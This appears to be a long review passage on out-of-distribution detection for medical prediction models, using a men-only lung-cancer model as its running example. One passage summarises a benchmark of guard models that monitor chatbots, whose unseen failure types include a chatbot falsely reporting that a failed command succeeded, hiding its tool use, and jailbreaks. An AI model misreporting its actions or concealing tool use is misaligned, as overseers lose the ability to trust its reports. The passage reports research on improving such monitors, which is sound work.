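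The signs of lung cancer may differ between men and women, judging by models built separately for each sex. In *Females and Males Show Differences in Early-Stage Transcriptomic Biomarkers of Lung Adenocarcinoma*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) used gene activity in 1,000 tumour samples to tell early cancers from advanced ones, choosing the most informative genes for each sex separately. With one selection method, the men's and women's lists shared three genes for adenocarcinoma and none for squamous-cell carcinoma.

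If those lists reflect biology, a men-only model would rely on the wrong genes in women. But they may partly reflect chance. When genes are selected from thousands of candidates using only a few hundred patients, two groups of men might also produce quite different lists. Liu and colleagues did not test the men's model on women, which would have been a more direct check. Telling an early tumour from an advanced one is also a different task from predicting who will develop cancer.

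Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *A Machine Learning-Based Investigation of Gender-Specific Prognosis of Lung Cancers*, built separate models for men and women to predict which of 28,458 American patients would survive. For three-year survival, the women's model was right 83% of the time and the men's 73%. Much of that difference may come from the women's higher survival rate rather than from the models. About 79% of the women and 68% of the men survived three years, so a rule that predicted survival for everybody would also be more accurate for women.

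### Why the results differ

Leaving out one sex should do least harm when the disease produces the same signs in both. That may be why the skin-cancer results changed so little, since a lesion's colour and outline probably mean much the same on a man's skin as on a woman's. But the same laboratory value can mean different things in men and women, which is an example of concept shift. Li and colleagues counted a liver enzyme as abnormal above 40 units in men but above 31 in women. A woman with a value of 35 would be in the healthy range for men, so a model trained only on men would have no basis for flagging her result.

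Where the signs differ enough between the sexes, adding the other sex to the training data may even make predictions worse. *Sex-specific machine learning classification models improve outcome prediction for abdominal aortic aneurysms* compares models for patients with a bulge in the body's main artery. For predicting outcomes in women, the AUROC averaged 0.87 over five random splits of the data with a model trained on women and 0.80 with one trained on both sexes. For men, it averaged 0.82 with a model trained on men and 0.72 with the mixed model. The study did not test the men's model on women, but if adding men's records makes predictions for women worse, a model trained only on men is unlikely to do better than the mixed one.

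Another reason is shortcuts, which are features that go along with the disease in the training data without being signs of it, like the chest drain. Sex itself can become a shortcut. In *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* (2025), Knopp, Bender and colleagues trained networks to detect narrowed leg arteries from images of the calf muscle, with data from 147 people. In the most extreme training set, all 24 people with the disease were men and all 24 healthy people were women, so a network could do well just by recognising men. The network trained on this set had an AUROC 0.21 lower on a test group in which both sexes had the disease equally often than on one with the same skew as the training data.

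A model trained only on men cannot learn to use sex as a shortcut for predicting disease, because the sick and healthy patients are all men. Training on both sexes can therefore introduce a problem that men-only training avoids, if sex and disease are closely linked in the data. A model trained only on men may still learn other shortcuts, and these may fail in women.

How much of the image a model receives may also matter. Gaur and colleagues compared Sybil with a second network, which was trained on a demographically similar part of the same screening trial and performed about equally well in men and women. That network receives only a small block of the scan around each nodule, while Sybil receives the whole chest. Sybil's developers showed that it could identify a person's sex, height and weight from the scan. Because the training data were so similar, the models' design is a likelier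 explanation for Sybil's gap between men and women than the number of women in the training data, although Gaur and colleagues did not prove that Sybil uses sex as a shortcut.

Some of the disagreement between studies is probably due to chance, because the experiments on liver cancer, skin lesions and leg arteries had few test patients. Only the chest X-ray experiments combined large datasets with a controlled sex mix. Almost all of these studies rely on the AUROC, so they could have missed errors in the predicted percentages like those in the invented regression above.

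When the training data include no women, a model's performance in women is therefore unknown, and may be good. Across these experiments, the measured loss in performance for the missing sex ranged from nothing detectable to an AUROC almost a tenth lower. Developers with data only on men cannot tell where in that range their lung-cancer model would fall, or whether it would fall outside it. In *Validation of a deep learning-based AI model for breast cancer risk stratification*, Pouplier, Sharma and colleagues take the same view of the reverse case, a breast-cancer model trained and validated only on women. They think the method may also work for men with breast cancer, once somebody has validated it on them.

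## The argument for checking the input before predicting, and the objections to it

The men-only model's test results are weak evidence of how well it works for women. Its output for a woman may look routine, and a wrong prediction can do serious harm before anyone notices. Because a clinician can assess her without the model, the hospital should use out-of-distribution detection to check whether a patient resembles the training data before anyone uses the prediction.

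This argument can justify withholding a prediction that turns out to be right. Let e_M be the chance of a serious error if the clinician relies on the model, e_R the chance if the hospital refers the patient instead, H the harm from such an error, and C the cost of a referral in staff time and extra tests. Referral is the better choice when

(e_M − e_R) × H > C

Suppose C is 1, H is 100 and e_R is 4%. Referral is then worthwhile if e_M is above 5%. If tests on men show that e_M is 3%, the hospital should use the model for men. Nobody has measured e_M for women. A doctor who thinks 3% and 13% are equally likely should expect 8% and refer a woman, even though there is an even chance that the model works as well for her as for men.

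The argument fails if clinicians make more errors with unfamiliar patients than the model does, or if a referral means months on a waiting list. In either case, withholding the prediction could leave the woman worse off.

### Lung-cancer models outside their original setting

*Limits in Generalizability Plague Lung Cancer Predictive Models*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a 2025 study of whether models' good test results hold for other groups of patients. Vanderbilt University researchers tested eight previously validated lung-cancer models on nine groups of patients. Some patients had nodules found in screening, some had nodules found by chance on a scan, and some had nodules suspicious enough for a biopsy. No model was best in every group. Models that read a single CT scan did well on screening nodules but less well on the others, and every model tested on the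 biopsied nodules did poorly.

Sybil, the network that predicts risk from a whole chest scan, had an AUROC of 0.88 for predicting cancer in held-out patients from the trial that supplied its training scans. Its AUROC was 0.78 in Vanderbilt's own screening programme, 0.70 for nodules found by chance at Vanderbilt, and 0.62 for biopsied nodules. But for nodules found by chance in Pittsburgh, it was 0.89. A model can therefore perform as well in a new setting as in the original one, but Sybil's developers could not have known from the original test which hospitals would be like Pittsburgh.

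Some of these drops probably reflect harder cases, which any model would get wrong more often. Biopsied nodules, for example, are ones that doctors could not judge from a scan. In another group, researchers had matched patients with and without cancer on nodule size, which removes an important clue. The Brock model, which uses nodule size, had an AUROC of 0.66 in that group and 0.89 in Pittsburgh. Unfamiliar kinds of patients probably explain some of the drop too. On the Vanderbilt nodules where Sybil scored 0.70, a model developed on similar patients scored 0.86, although it also used a blood test.

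The study's lead author concludes that one external test is not enough and that developers should test a model at several institutions and in several clinical settings.

### Missing warnings and missing feedback

A model's confidence often stays high when a case is unfamiliar. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Li, Lu and colleagues tested this on 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They flagged an image when a classifier's confidence fell below a threshold, which they set so that it wrongly flagged 5% of familiar images. On average, more than 60% of the unfamiliar images were not flagged.

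More elaborate measures of uncertainty can depend, as the model itself does, on new cases resembling earlier ones. Conformal prediction, for example, produces a list of possible diagnoses and guarantees that the list will include the right one in a chosen share of cases, such as 95%. The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble those used to calibrate the method. *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* applies conformal prediction to slides of lung tissue and warns that the guarantee may not hold when slides come from a different kind of tissue, patient group or device, so its system checks for such slides.

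Evidence from clinical use is also scarce. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) describes an analysis of 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 2025. Researchers had evaluated only three of them for clinical effectiveness, and only 2.5% were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time. A hospital that buys such a device can rarely look up how it affected patients, let alone how it affected a small group of them.

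### Why the check comes before the prediction is shown

The software could show every prediction and add a warning when the input is unfamiliar. The risk is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, singles out an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of this bias. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

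Those gaps overstate the damage from wrong suggestions, because each gap also includes the benefit of right ones. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* makes a fairer comparison by measuring how accurately people read X-rays before and after they saw the AI's output. Wrong output lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. Right output raised it by 13.4 points overall and by 13.0 points among students.

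These figures can also support showing the prediction. If right and wrong predictions have those average effects, showing them improves overall accuracy as long as they are right more than about 26% of the time, or 42% for students. A model could be much less accurate for women than for men and still exceed these thresholds. The argument for withholding its prediction therefore has to depend on some errors being far more harmful than others. If the model underestimates a woman's risk and she is sent home without a scan, that error may do more harm than several correct predictions do good.

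A warning beside the prediction might prevent such errors, but people sometimes follow advice they distrust. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who mostly relied on their own judgement rather than AI advice.

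An AI suggestion can also make clinicians more confident without making them more accurate. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the software suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested the wrong one. They reported more confidence when the software was on, though the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058). A hospital can avoid these effects by checking the patient's record first and asking for the clinician's judgement before showing any percentage.

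### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that detecting unfamiliar patients is a poor substitute for detecting wrong predictions, which is what the hospital wants. A model can be right about an unfamiliar patient, and rejecting that case wastes a good prediction. It can also be wrong about a familiar patient, whose case an OOD detector is designed to let through.

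To measure the difference, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector, one that flags every unfamiliar image and no familiar ones. They applied it to two kinds of image classifier and 27 mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar images. In some mixtures, the unfamiliar images showed types of object absent from training, so the classifier could not name them correctly. The detector still typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. In mixtures where the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones, it missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many correct answers. For example, moderately brightening the images lowered one classifier's accuracy from 94% to 80%, so rejecting all the brightened images would have discarded four correct answers for every wrong one.

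The woman is more like a brightened image than an image of a new type of object. Her risk of lung cancer has a correct value, and the men-only model may come close to it. The model will also make wrong predictions for some men, and even a perfect detector will not flag them.

Guérin and colleagues recommend judging a detector by how many of the model's errors it catches. That is easy with labelled images. For the men-only model it would take women's records with known outcomes, and a hospital with enough of those could test the model on women directly. Errors in predicted risk also become visible only across many patients, often years later. If a woman with a predicted risk of 2% develops cancer, the prediction may still have been right, since two in every hundred such women would be expected to. The hospital can measure how unfamiliar a patient is to the model on the day she arrives, but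 whether that measurement is a useful substitute depends on how often unfamiliar patients get worse predictions. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* provides some evidence that they do, since every model in it did worse on the 1% of patients with the highest novelty scores.

Li and colleagues argue that many detectors do not measure unfamiliarity either. A common type of detector uses the features that a classifier has learned for its own task. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart and then gave it pictures of dogs. Its training had not required it to learn how dogs differ from cats, so it represented them in nearly the same way. A detector based on those features had an AUROC of 0.537 for telling the dogs from the familiar images, barely better than guessing. Training a model only on men likewise does not require it to learn what distinguishes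 women.

Other detectors ignore the classifier and measure how rare a case is in the training data. Li and colleagues object that a rare case is not necessarily one from a different population. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a case x comes from another population depends on the ratio

p(x | other population) / p(x | training population)

A rarity score measures how uncommon an input is among the training patients, but not how common it is among the unfamiliar patients the detector is meant to catch. In UK Biobank, the average height is 175.6 cm for men and 162.5 cm for women. If the standard deviation is 7 cm for both, a height of 190 cm is slightly rarer among men than a height of 162.5 cm, so a very tall man would get a higher rarity score than a woman of average height. But 162.5 cm is about six times as common among women as among men, while 190 cm is about 270 times as common among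 men as among women. A detector designed to find women would therefore flag short patients and ignore tall ones, but a detector built only from men's records has no basis for choosing between them.

This is a strong objection to particular detectors, and Li and colleagues respond by calling for better ones. It does not apply to an eligibility check, which uses outside knowledge about the training data. *Predictive modeling of significance thresholding in activation likelihood estimation meta-analysis* describes such a check on a model used to combine brain-imaging studies. The model was inaccurate on a real dataset whose experiments reported many more points of brain activity than any in training. Because the researchers knew the exact range of their training data, they could restrict the model to datasets of 10 to 150 experiments, with no more than 300 subjects per experiment.

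### Better data instead of a check

When developers know about a gap in the training data, filling it is better than relying on a detector. For the men-only model, that means adding women. A detector can block a bad prediction but cannot replace it with a good one. In the chest X-ray experiments, training on both sexes largely removed the harm from leaving one out. The Vanderbilt researchers recommend adjusting a lung-cancer model to patients from the hospital that will use it and correcting for differences between scanners.

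Li and colleagues also think that for mild shifts, such as scans from another hospital, users may prefer a model that still predicts accurately to one that only flags the shift. Training a model to flag unfamiliar inputs can make it less accurate on shifted ones. When they trained a classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a set of outside images, it became better at detecting most kinds of new object, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%.

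Developers who have few images from some groups of patients can try to generate more. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* describes adding synthetic images to the training data and then testing the classifiers on patients from other hospitals or populations. This approach is promising for groups that are rare in the data, but a generator trained only on men's scans would have no examples of lung cancer in women to learn from.

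New data also take time, because to learn whether a six-year risk prediction is right for women, researchers must follow women for six years or find records that go back that far. Until then, the hospital has to decide what to do with the next woman who arrives. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of AI for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, recommends that a system abstain or lower its stated confidence when a patient differs materially from those in the development data. *Out of distribution learning in bioinformatics* cites a similar view, that after a major shift it is often safer to reject extreme cases than to attempt an adapted prediction.

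Developers can collect data only on groups they have thought of. Sex is an obvious one, but they may not think of a new scanner setting or an unusual combination of illnesses. A detector can help them find such gaps in the data, because they can see from a cluster of flagged patients where to collect data next.

### Models trained on very broad data

Some newer models learn from such varied data that it is hard to say which patients are outside it. CheXzero, for example, started from a general model of images and text and then learned from chest X-rays and radiologists' reports on them. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 X-rays. For three common findings, CheXzero was about as accurate as the radiologists or better, with AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.94. But the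 rate at which it missed disease differed more between women and men than the radiologists' rate did.

On MIMIC, a collection of 357,167 X-rays from Boston, CheXzero was more likely to call a diseased patient's X-ray clear if the patient was a woman, Black or under 40. CheXzero had also been trained on MIMIC, where women accounted for 48% of the images and Black patients for 16%, so an OOD detector would probably not flag either group. Guérin and colleagues warn about this kind of error on familiar patients. Finding such errors requires testing the model separately on each group.

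The size of the bias is uncertain. Groups in which CheXzero missed more disease also tended to have fewer false positives, so some of the difference may come from applying one cut-off to groups with different rates of disease. In a Spanish image collection, the largest gap between women and men was 24 percentage points, for multiple nodules. Yang and colleagues give a narrow confidence interval of 22.5 to 26.0 points, but only 102 images had that finding. By a rough calculation, chance could move the gap by 15 points or more in either direction.

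In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) found much smaller differences. They gave 286 published radiology cases to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, changing only the patient's stated sex and race. Four of 72 comparisons by sex and ten of 216 by race were statistically significant. Horiuchi and colleagues conclude that the models are biased, but they did not correct for the number of tests, and chance alone would produce about four significant results by sex and 11 by race. Because the images stayed the same, the experiment could not show whether the models read women's scans less accurately than men's.

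Even a model with very broad training can meet cases that its developers did not prepare it for. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) studies this with guard models, which flag unsafe chatbot conversations. These were built on language models trained on vast amounts of text. Feng and colleagues trained the guard models on examples of safe and unsafe conversations but left out seven kinds of failure, such as a chatbot reporting that a failed command had succeeded. They call the resulting benchmark MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

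A guard model alone caught an average of 39% of unfamiliar failures when its false alarm rate on familiar safe conversations was 1%. Feng and colleagues raised this to 45% by adding a detector that measures how far a conversation lies from the safe training examples. Detection rose from 46% to 65% for jailbreaks, in which users trick a chatbot into breaking its rules, but only from 0% to 2% for insecure computer code. In another family of models, a small guard model with detectors did at least as well as one about 20 times larger without them.

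Feng and colleagues also tested whether more varied training would make the detector unnecessary. They trained guard models on six of the seven kinds of failure and tested them on the seventh. They compared these models with the pooled detections of separate guard models, each trained on only one of the six. If variety itself helped, the models trained on all six should have done better. They were clearly better on a few kinds of failure, including chatbots that hide their use of tools, but little better on most.

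A medical model could have a similar gap. Suppose a general model has been trained on millions of women's X-rays, but its developers use only men's outcomes to train it to predict lung cancer. The model would then have no training data on how women's X-rays relate to later cancer, even though the images themselves would be familiar.

A detector can also raise false alarms. When Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the guard model with the distance-based detector flagged 98.4% of them, while the guard model alone flagged none. After they added 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data, it flagged 7.6% and still caught 45% of the real failures. A hospital could similarly stop a detector from flagging women by adding some women's records to the reference data. But Feng and colleagues knew that the Swahili conversations were harmless, whereas the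 hospital would be removing the warning before anyone knew whether the model's predictions for women were right.

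## How a detector scores a new patient

Some detectors compute the novelty score from the prediction model's output alone. Others compare the patient with the training patients, using either their records or the features of their scans, which are lists of numbers that a neural network produces to summarize each image. A third approach trains the detector on examples it should reject.

### Model confidence and energy

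The cheapest detector treats an unsure prediction as a sign of an unfamiliar patient. A classifier usually computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer. The softmax function turns the logits f₁, f₂, … into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(fᵢ) / (e^(f₁) + e^(f₂) + …)

Model confidence is the largest of these probabilities, which is why researchers also call it the maximum softmax probability. The novelty score is

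s = 1 − (largest pᵢ)

This score needs no extra training and no access to the training data, so a hospital could add it to a model it has bought. Hong and colleagues credit it with starting the field, as a simple baseline for later methods to beat.

This detector fails for the woman in the thought experiment. One version of the invented regression gives a never-smoking woman a 99.3% probability of not developing cancer (a predicted risk of 0.67%), but gives a man with 40 pack-years only 95.3%. Her novelty score is therefore 0.0067 and his is 0.047. The detector rates him as seven times as novel as her, even though he is a typical patient for this model. No threshold can fix this, because the lowest risk the model gives any man is also 0.67%, so a threshold low enough to flag her would flag practically every man too.

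This score measures how close a prediction is to 50%, but a prediction can be close to 50% for reasons unrelated to how unfamiliar the patient is. Hong and colleagues divide uncertainty into three parts. The first is inherent in the data, as when the same record fits both people who fall ill and people who don't. The second comes from a poor fit between the model and its training data, and the third from a mismatch between the new case and the training data. Only the third concerns OOD detection. The uncertainty about the man is mostly of the first kind, since many heavy smokers never develop lung cancer, and records from more men would not remove it.

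The energy score tries to do better by using information that softmax discards:

E = −log(e^(f₁) + e^(f₂) + …)

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 0 and 5 give a confidence of 99.3%, and so do logits of 10 and 15. The energy is about −5 for the first pair and −15 for the second. Image classifiers often produce larger logits for familiar images, so a high energy suggests an unfamiliar one. The related max-logit score is the largest logit with its sign reversed.

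The energy score does not help with the invented regression, which has only one logit. If "no cancer" has a fixed logit of 0 and the logit for "cancer" is the model's log-odds, the energy is log(1 − p), where p is the predicted risk. A never-smoking woman and a never-smoking man with the same predicted risk therefore get the same energy.

### Why classifiers stay confident far from their data

A model's confidence can even rise as a case becomes less like the training data. Suppose a clerk types 400 pack-years instead of 40. In the invented regression, each pack-year adds 0.05 to the log-odds, so the total is −5 + 20 = 15 and the predicted risk is 99.99997%. The model is least confident at 100 pack-years, where the risk is 50%. Above that, each additional pack-year makes it more confident, although no man in the training data smoked nearly that much.

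Many neural networks behave the same way because they are made of linear pieces joined together. If one input keeps increasing, the case eventually reaches the last piece, where the log-odds follow a straight line. Unless that line is flat, the probability approaches 0 or 100%.

Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, tested this on intensive-care records. They trained several kinds of model to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data, using 21,139 stays in a Boston hospital and, separately, 38,072 stays in hospitals across the United States. Each record contained 588 features. They picked one feature at random, multiplied it by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 in every test record, and checked whether the models' uncertainty separated the corrupted records from the originals. They repeated this with 100 different features.

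A useful score should separate corrupted records from real ones better as the corruption grows. For most models, the AUROC for OOD detection instead fell well below 0.5, so the corrupted records usually got lower novelty scores than the real ones. Calibrating a network's probabilities on ordinary patients did not prevent this.

Four methods did not follow the trend. Two of them, a density model and an autoencoder, do not use the predicted risk. The third was an unusual ensemble, and the fourth was a network that learns a range of values for each coefficient. That network was poor at its main task of predicting death, with an AUROC of 0.63 in the Boston data, compared with about 0.85 for ordinary networks.

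### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task from different starting points or on different samples of the data. The idea is that the models should agree where the data taught them all the same thing and differ where they had to guess. If M models predict risks p₁ to p_M with average p̄, the novelty score can be their standard deviation:

s = √( [(p₁ − p̄)² + … + (p_M − p̄)²] / M )

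Monte Carlo dropout, a variant that takes less computation, runs one network several times, each time with a random selection of its units switched off, and measures how much the predictions vary.

In the invented regression, this works when the models start from different values. Training on men fixes the sum of the constant a and the sex coefficient w at −5, but the split between them depends on the starting values. Suppose three models end with a at −1.5, −2.5 and −3.5. All three give a never-smoking man a risk of 0.67%, so his novelty score is zero. For a never-smoking woman, they predict 18%, 7.6% and 2.9%. The standard deviation is 6.4 percentage points, so the detector would easily flag her.

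But if all three models start at zero, they all predict 7.6% for her and her score is zero too. The same happens if the developers leave sex out of the inputs. Agreement between models is evidence that a patient resembles the training data only if the models could have disagreed, and developers have to make that possible. The unusual ensemble in Ulmer and colleagues' experiment did so by pulling each network towards its own random set of coefficients, while ordinary ensembles failed the corruption test.

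One reason for such failures is that when log-odds are very large, even big differences between them barely change the predicted risk. If one model gives a corrupted record log-odds of 15 and another gives it 20, the odds differ considerably, but both predicted risks round to 100%, so the standard deviation of the risks is almost zero.

Ensembles can do well on cases closer to the training data. In *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), Woodland, Patel and colleagues studied programs that outline the liver on scans for planning radiotherapy. They counted a scan as OOD if the program's outline overlapped too little with the correct one, so their figures measure how well a score detects failed outlines, not unfamiliar patients. On 27 magnetic resonance (MRI) scans, disagreement among five networks had an AUROC of 0.96, and Monte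 Carlo dropout separated good from failed outlines perfectly. Plain model confidence, which takes the least computation, also reached 0.96, so the extra networks brought no gain on these scans.

### Distance from the training patients

Distance-based detectors ignore the prediction and measure how far the patient lies from the training patients. The Mahalanobis distance D measures how far a case x is from the training average μ, taking into account how much each feature varies and how the features vary together:

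D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x and μ are lists of feature values, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of the features' variances and how strongly each pair moves together. If the features are independent, the detector only has to subtract the average from each feature's value, divide by the standard deviation, square the result, and add up the squares.

Take two invented features. The men in the training data have an average lung volume of 6.5 litres, with a standard deviation of 0.8, and an average of 40 pack-years, with a standard deviation of 15. A woman has a lung volume of 4.7 litres and 25 pack-years. Her squared distance is

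((4.7 − 6.5) / 0.8)² + ((25 − 40) / 15)² = 5.06 + 1 = 6.06

If the two features are independent and normally distributed, 95% of men have a squared distance below 5.99. A detector with that threshold would only just flag her, since 4.8% of the men are at least as far from the average as she is, and small changes in the numbers could reverse the result.

| Patient | Lung volume (litres) | Pack-years | Squared distance | Flagged? |
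|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 4.7 | 25 | 6.06 | Yes |
| Woman | 4.8 | 25 | 5.52 | No |
| Woman | 4.7 | 40 | 5.06 | No |
| Man | 6.5 | 80 | 7.11 | Yes |

The third patient has the same lungs as the first and has smoked more, yet the detector passes her because her smoking history is typical of the men in the training data. It flags the man even though he belongs to the population the model was trained on.

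The squared distance also depends on the correlation between the features. If the men who smoked more tended to have smaller lungs (a correlation of −0.5), small lungs with light smoking would be a rare combination, and the first woman's squared distance would rise to 11.1. If the correlation were +0.5, the squared distance would fall to 5.1 and she would pass.

Adding more features can make the detector less likely to flag her. Suppose it uses eight further independent features on which women do not differ from men. Each adds 1 to the squared distance on average, so hers would be about 14. But the threshold that 95% of men stay below rises from 5.99 to 18.3, and the chance of flagging her falls to about 14%. If a detector uses many blood tests and diagnoses, ordinary variation in most of them may mask a large difference in one or two.

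Scans make this problem worse, because a network may produce many thousands of features. Woodland and colleagues first applied the Mahalanobis distance to all the features from one of their MRI programs, trained on 337 scans. That many scans can vary around their average in at most 336 independent directions, so they give no information about normal variation in the others. Inverting the covariance matrix took 2.6 hours, and the resulting distances were useless for detecting failures. The average distance was about 1,200 for the training scans and about 1.5 billion for the test scans, whether or not the liver outline had failed, and the AUROC was 0.48. The AUROC rose to 0.93 after they condensed the features to 256 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the training data vary most.

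The Mahalanobis distance can also mislead when the training patients form separate groups. If half the men had never smoked and the other half had about 40 pack-years, the average would be about 20. A patient with 20 pack-years would then have a distance of about zero, although nobody in the training data had a similar smoking history.

Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this by comparing the patient with individual training patients:

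s = ‖f(x) − f(z_k)‖

Here f(x) is the list of the patient's features, z_k is the kth most similar training patient, and the bars stand for straight-line distance. The detector computes the distance from the new patient to every training patient, sorts the results and takes the kth smallest. Developers have to put the features on a common scale first, or a difference of one litre of lung volume would count only as much as a difference of one pack-year.

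The score also depends on k. With k = 1, a single small man with a similar smoking history makes the woman look familiar. In the two-feature example, 10,000 training men would include about 15 within a quarter of a standard deviation of her, and about 300 that close to an average man. With a moderate k, she would be further from her neighbours than most men are from theirs, but she would hardly be isolated.

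*Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* shows how much the choice of distance can matter. The researchers trained a network on 832 samples of sarcoma, a cancer of bone and soft tissue, and condensed each sample to 500 features. They then tested how well different scores could tell brain tumours from sarcomas. The AUROC was 0.607 for Mahalanobis distance, 0.905 for plain squared distance to the average, which ignores covariance, and 0.974 for nearest-neighbour distance. A score that compares the direction of a sample's features with the main direction of each class was slightly higher, at 0.975. Mahalanobis distance probably did worst because its covariance estimates were poor, since the sarcomas came from 65 classes with about 13 training samples in each.

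Woodland and colleagues also found that nearest-neighbour distance beat Mahalanobis distance on the full set of features for all four programs they compared, but neither distance was reliably better than model confidence. For one MRI program, the best nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.98 and confidence had 0.45. Only three of that program's 352 outlines counted as good, however, so the 0.98 is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. For a program that outlines the liver on CT scans, confidence did better, at 0.72 against 0.65. They tried many settings for each score and reported the best result on the test scans, which makes the figures optimistic.

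### Density models and autoencoders

A density model learns how common each combination of values is among the training patients. Its novelty score is the negative logarithm of the density p(x) at the new patient's values:

s = −log p(x)

If the model assumes a normal distribution, this score equals D²/2 plus a constant, where D is the Mahalanobis distance, so the two rank patients identically. More flexible models can represent separate groups and curved relationships, but they still measure only how rare a patient is among men.

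An autoencoder is a network that compresses a record into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. Training on men teaches it the regularities in men's records. Its score is the reconstruction error:

s = ‖x − x̂‖²

where x̂ is the rebuilt record. The expectation is that records unlike the training data will not survive the compression.

Both methods passed Ulmer and colleagues' corruption test, in which one value was far out of line with the rest of the record. On the sarcoma data, a simple reconstruction method had an AUROC of 0.931, between the scores of the two distance methods.

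An autoencoder can reconstruct an unfamiliar patient well if she fits the pattern it has learned. Suppose that taller men have larger lungs, and that a simple autoencoder compresses height and lung volume into one number for body size. A woman who is 162.5 cm tall with a lung volume of 4.7 litres is about 1.9 standard deviations below the men's average in height (taking a standard deviation of 7 cm) and 2.25 below it in lung volume. Because both measurements are low by similar amounts, one number describes her well, and her squared error, in standardised units, is 0.07. A man of average height whose lungs are one standard deviation larger than average has an error of 0.5, about seven times hers. The score measures how far a patient departs from the learned relationship between height and lung volume, so it doesn't penalise her for being unusually small in both.

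### Detectors trained on foreign examples

Developers who can guess which cases will cause trouble can collect some and train a detector to recognise them, a method called outlier exposure. The detector is an ordinary classifier with two answers, familiar and foreign, and its novelty score is the probability of the second. With equal numbers of both in training, an ideal detector would compute

s = q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

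where p(x) is the density of the case among familiar patients and q(x) its density among the foreign examples. This supplies the comparison that a rarity score lacks. In the earlier height example, 162.5 cm was about six times as common among women as among men, so a detector trained on the heights of both would give it a score of 6/7, or 0.86. It would give 190 cm, a height far more common among men, a score of 0.004. The weakness is that q(x) describes only the foreign cases the developers thought to collect.

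An early medical test used X-rays of the wrong part of the body, which a filing mistake could send to a chest X-ray model. In *A knee cannot have lung disease*, Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2023) trained CheXNet, a widely used network for diagnosing lung conditions, on the NIH chest X-rays. They then tested it on three other collections, which contained X-rays of various body parts, of arms and shoulders, and of children's hands. On its own, the network rejected none of these images because it had no mechanism for doing so, so its AUROC of 0.5 for OOD detection is only a baseline.

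Wollek and colleagues added foreign images to the network's training data. CheXNet gave a separate probability for each of 14 conditions and for "no finding". It was trained to give a high probability of "no finding" for a healthy chest and zero on all 15 outputs for a foreign image. In use, the system accepts an image if at least one output exceeds its threshold and rejects it otherwise.

This method had an average AUROC of 0.999 across the three collections when trained with 3,088 foreign images, half of them X-rays of various body parts and half everyday photographs. Mahalanobis distance reached 0.982 without foreign examples. Max-logit and energy scored only 0.726 and 0.724, even though the test images were far-OOD. Adding the foreign images did not noticeably harm the diagnosis of lung disease unless they greatly outnumbered the chest X-rays.

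The choice of foreign images mattered more than their number. A network trained to reject children's hands recognised other children's hands perfectly, but its AUROC was only 0.71 on X-rays of various body parts. Training on photographs alone gave an average AUROC of 0.913, which suggests that variety helps even when the images are unlike those a hospital would encounter. All the familiar images came from the NIH collection, so the experiment could not measure how often the system would reject a normal chest X-ray from another hospital. The experiment also provides no evidence that the system would reject a woman's chest X-ray if all its familiar images were of men, because the foreign images trained it to recognise images that do not show a chest.

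A more recent detector, RF-Deep, takes on the harder task of telling one chest disease from another. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025), in *Random forest-based out-of-distribution detection for robust lung cancer segmentation*, built it for a program that outlines lung tumours on CT scans, and first tested it on 603 scans. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025), in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, a longer study revised in 2026, extended the test to 2,232 scans. On scans of other diseases, the outlining program often marks a "tumour" that isn't there, and RF-Deep examines the area around it:

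1. The program marks everything that it takes for a tumour.
2. RF-Deep cuts out four cubes, each 12.8 cm across, that contain the marked area.
3. The program's own network converts each cube into features, from fine texture to overall shape.
4. A random forest, which combines 1,000 decision trees, estimates the probability that each cube comes from a foreign scan. The average over the four cubes is the novelty score.

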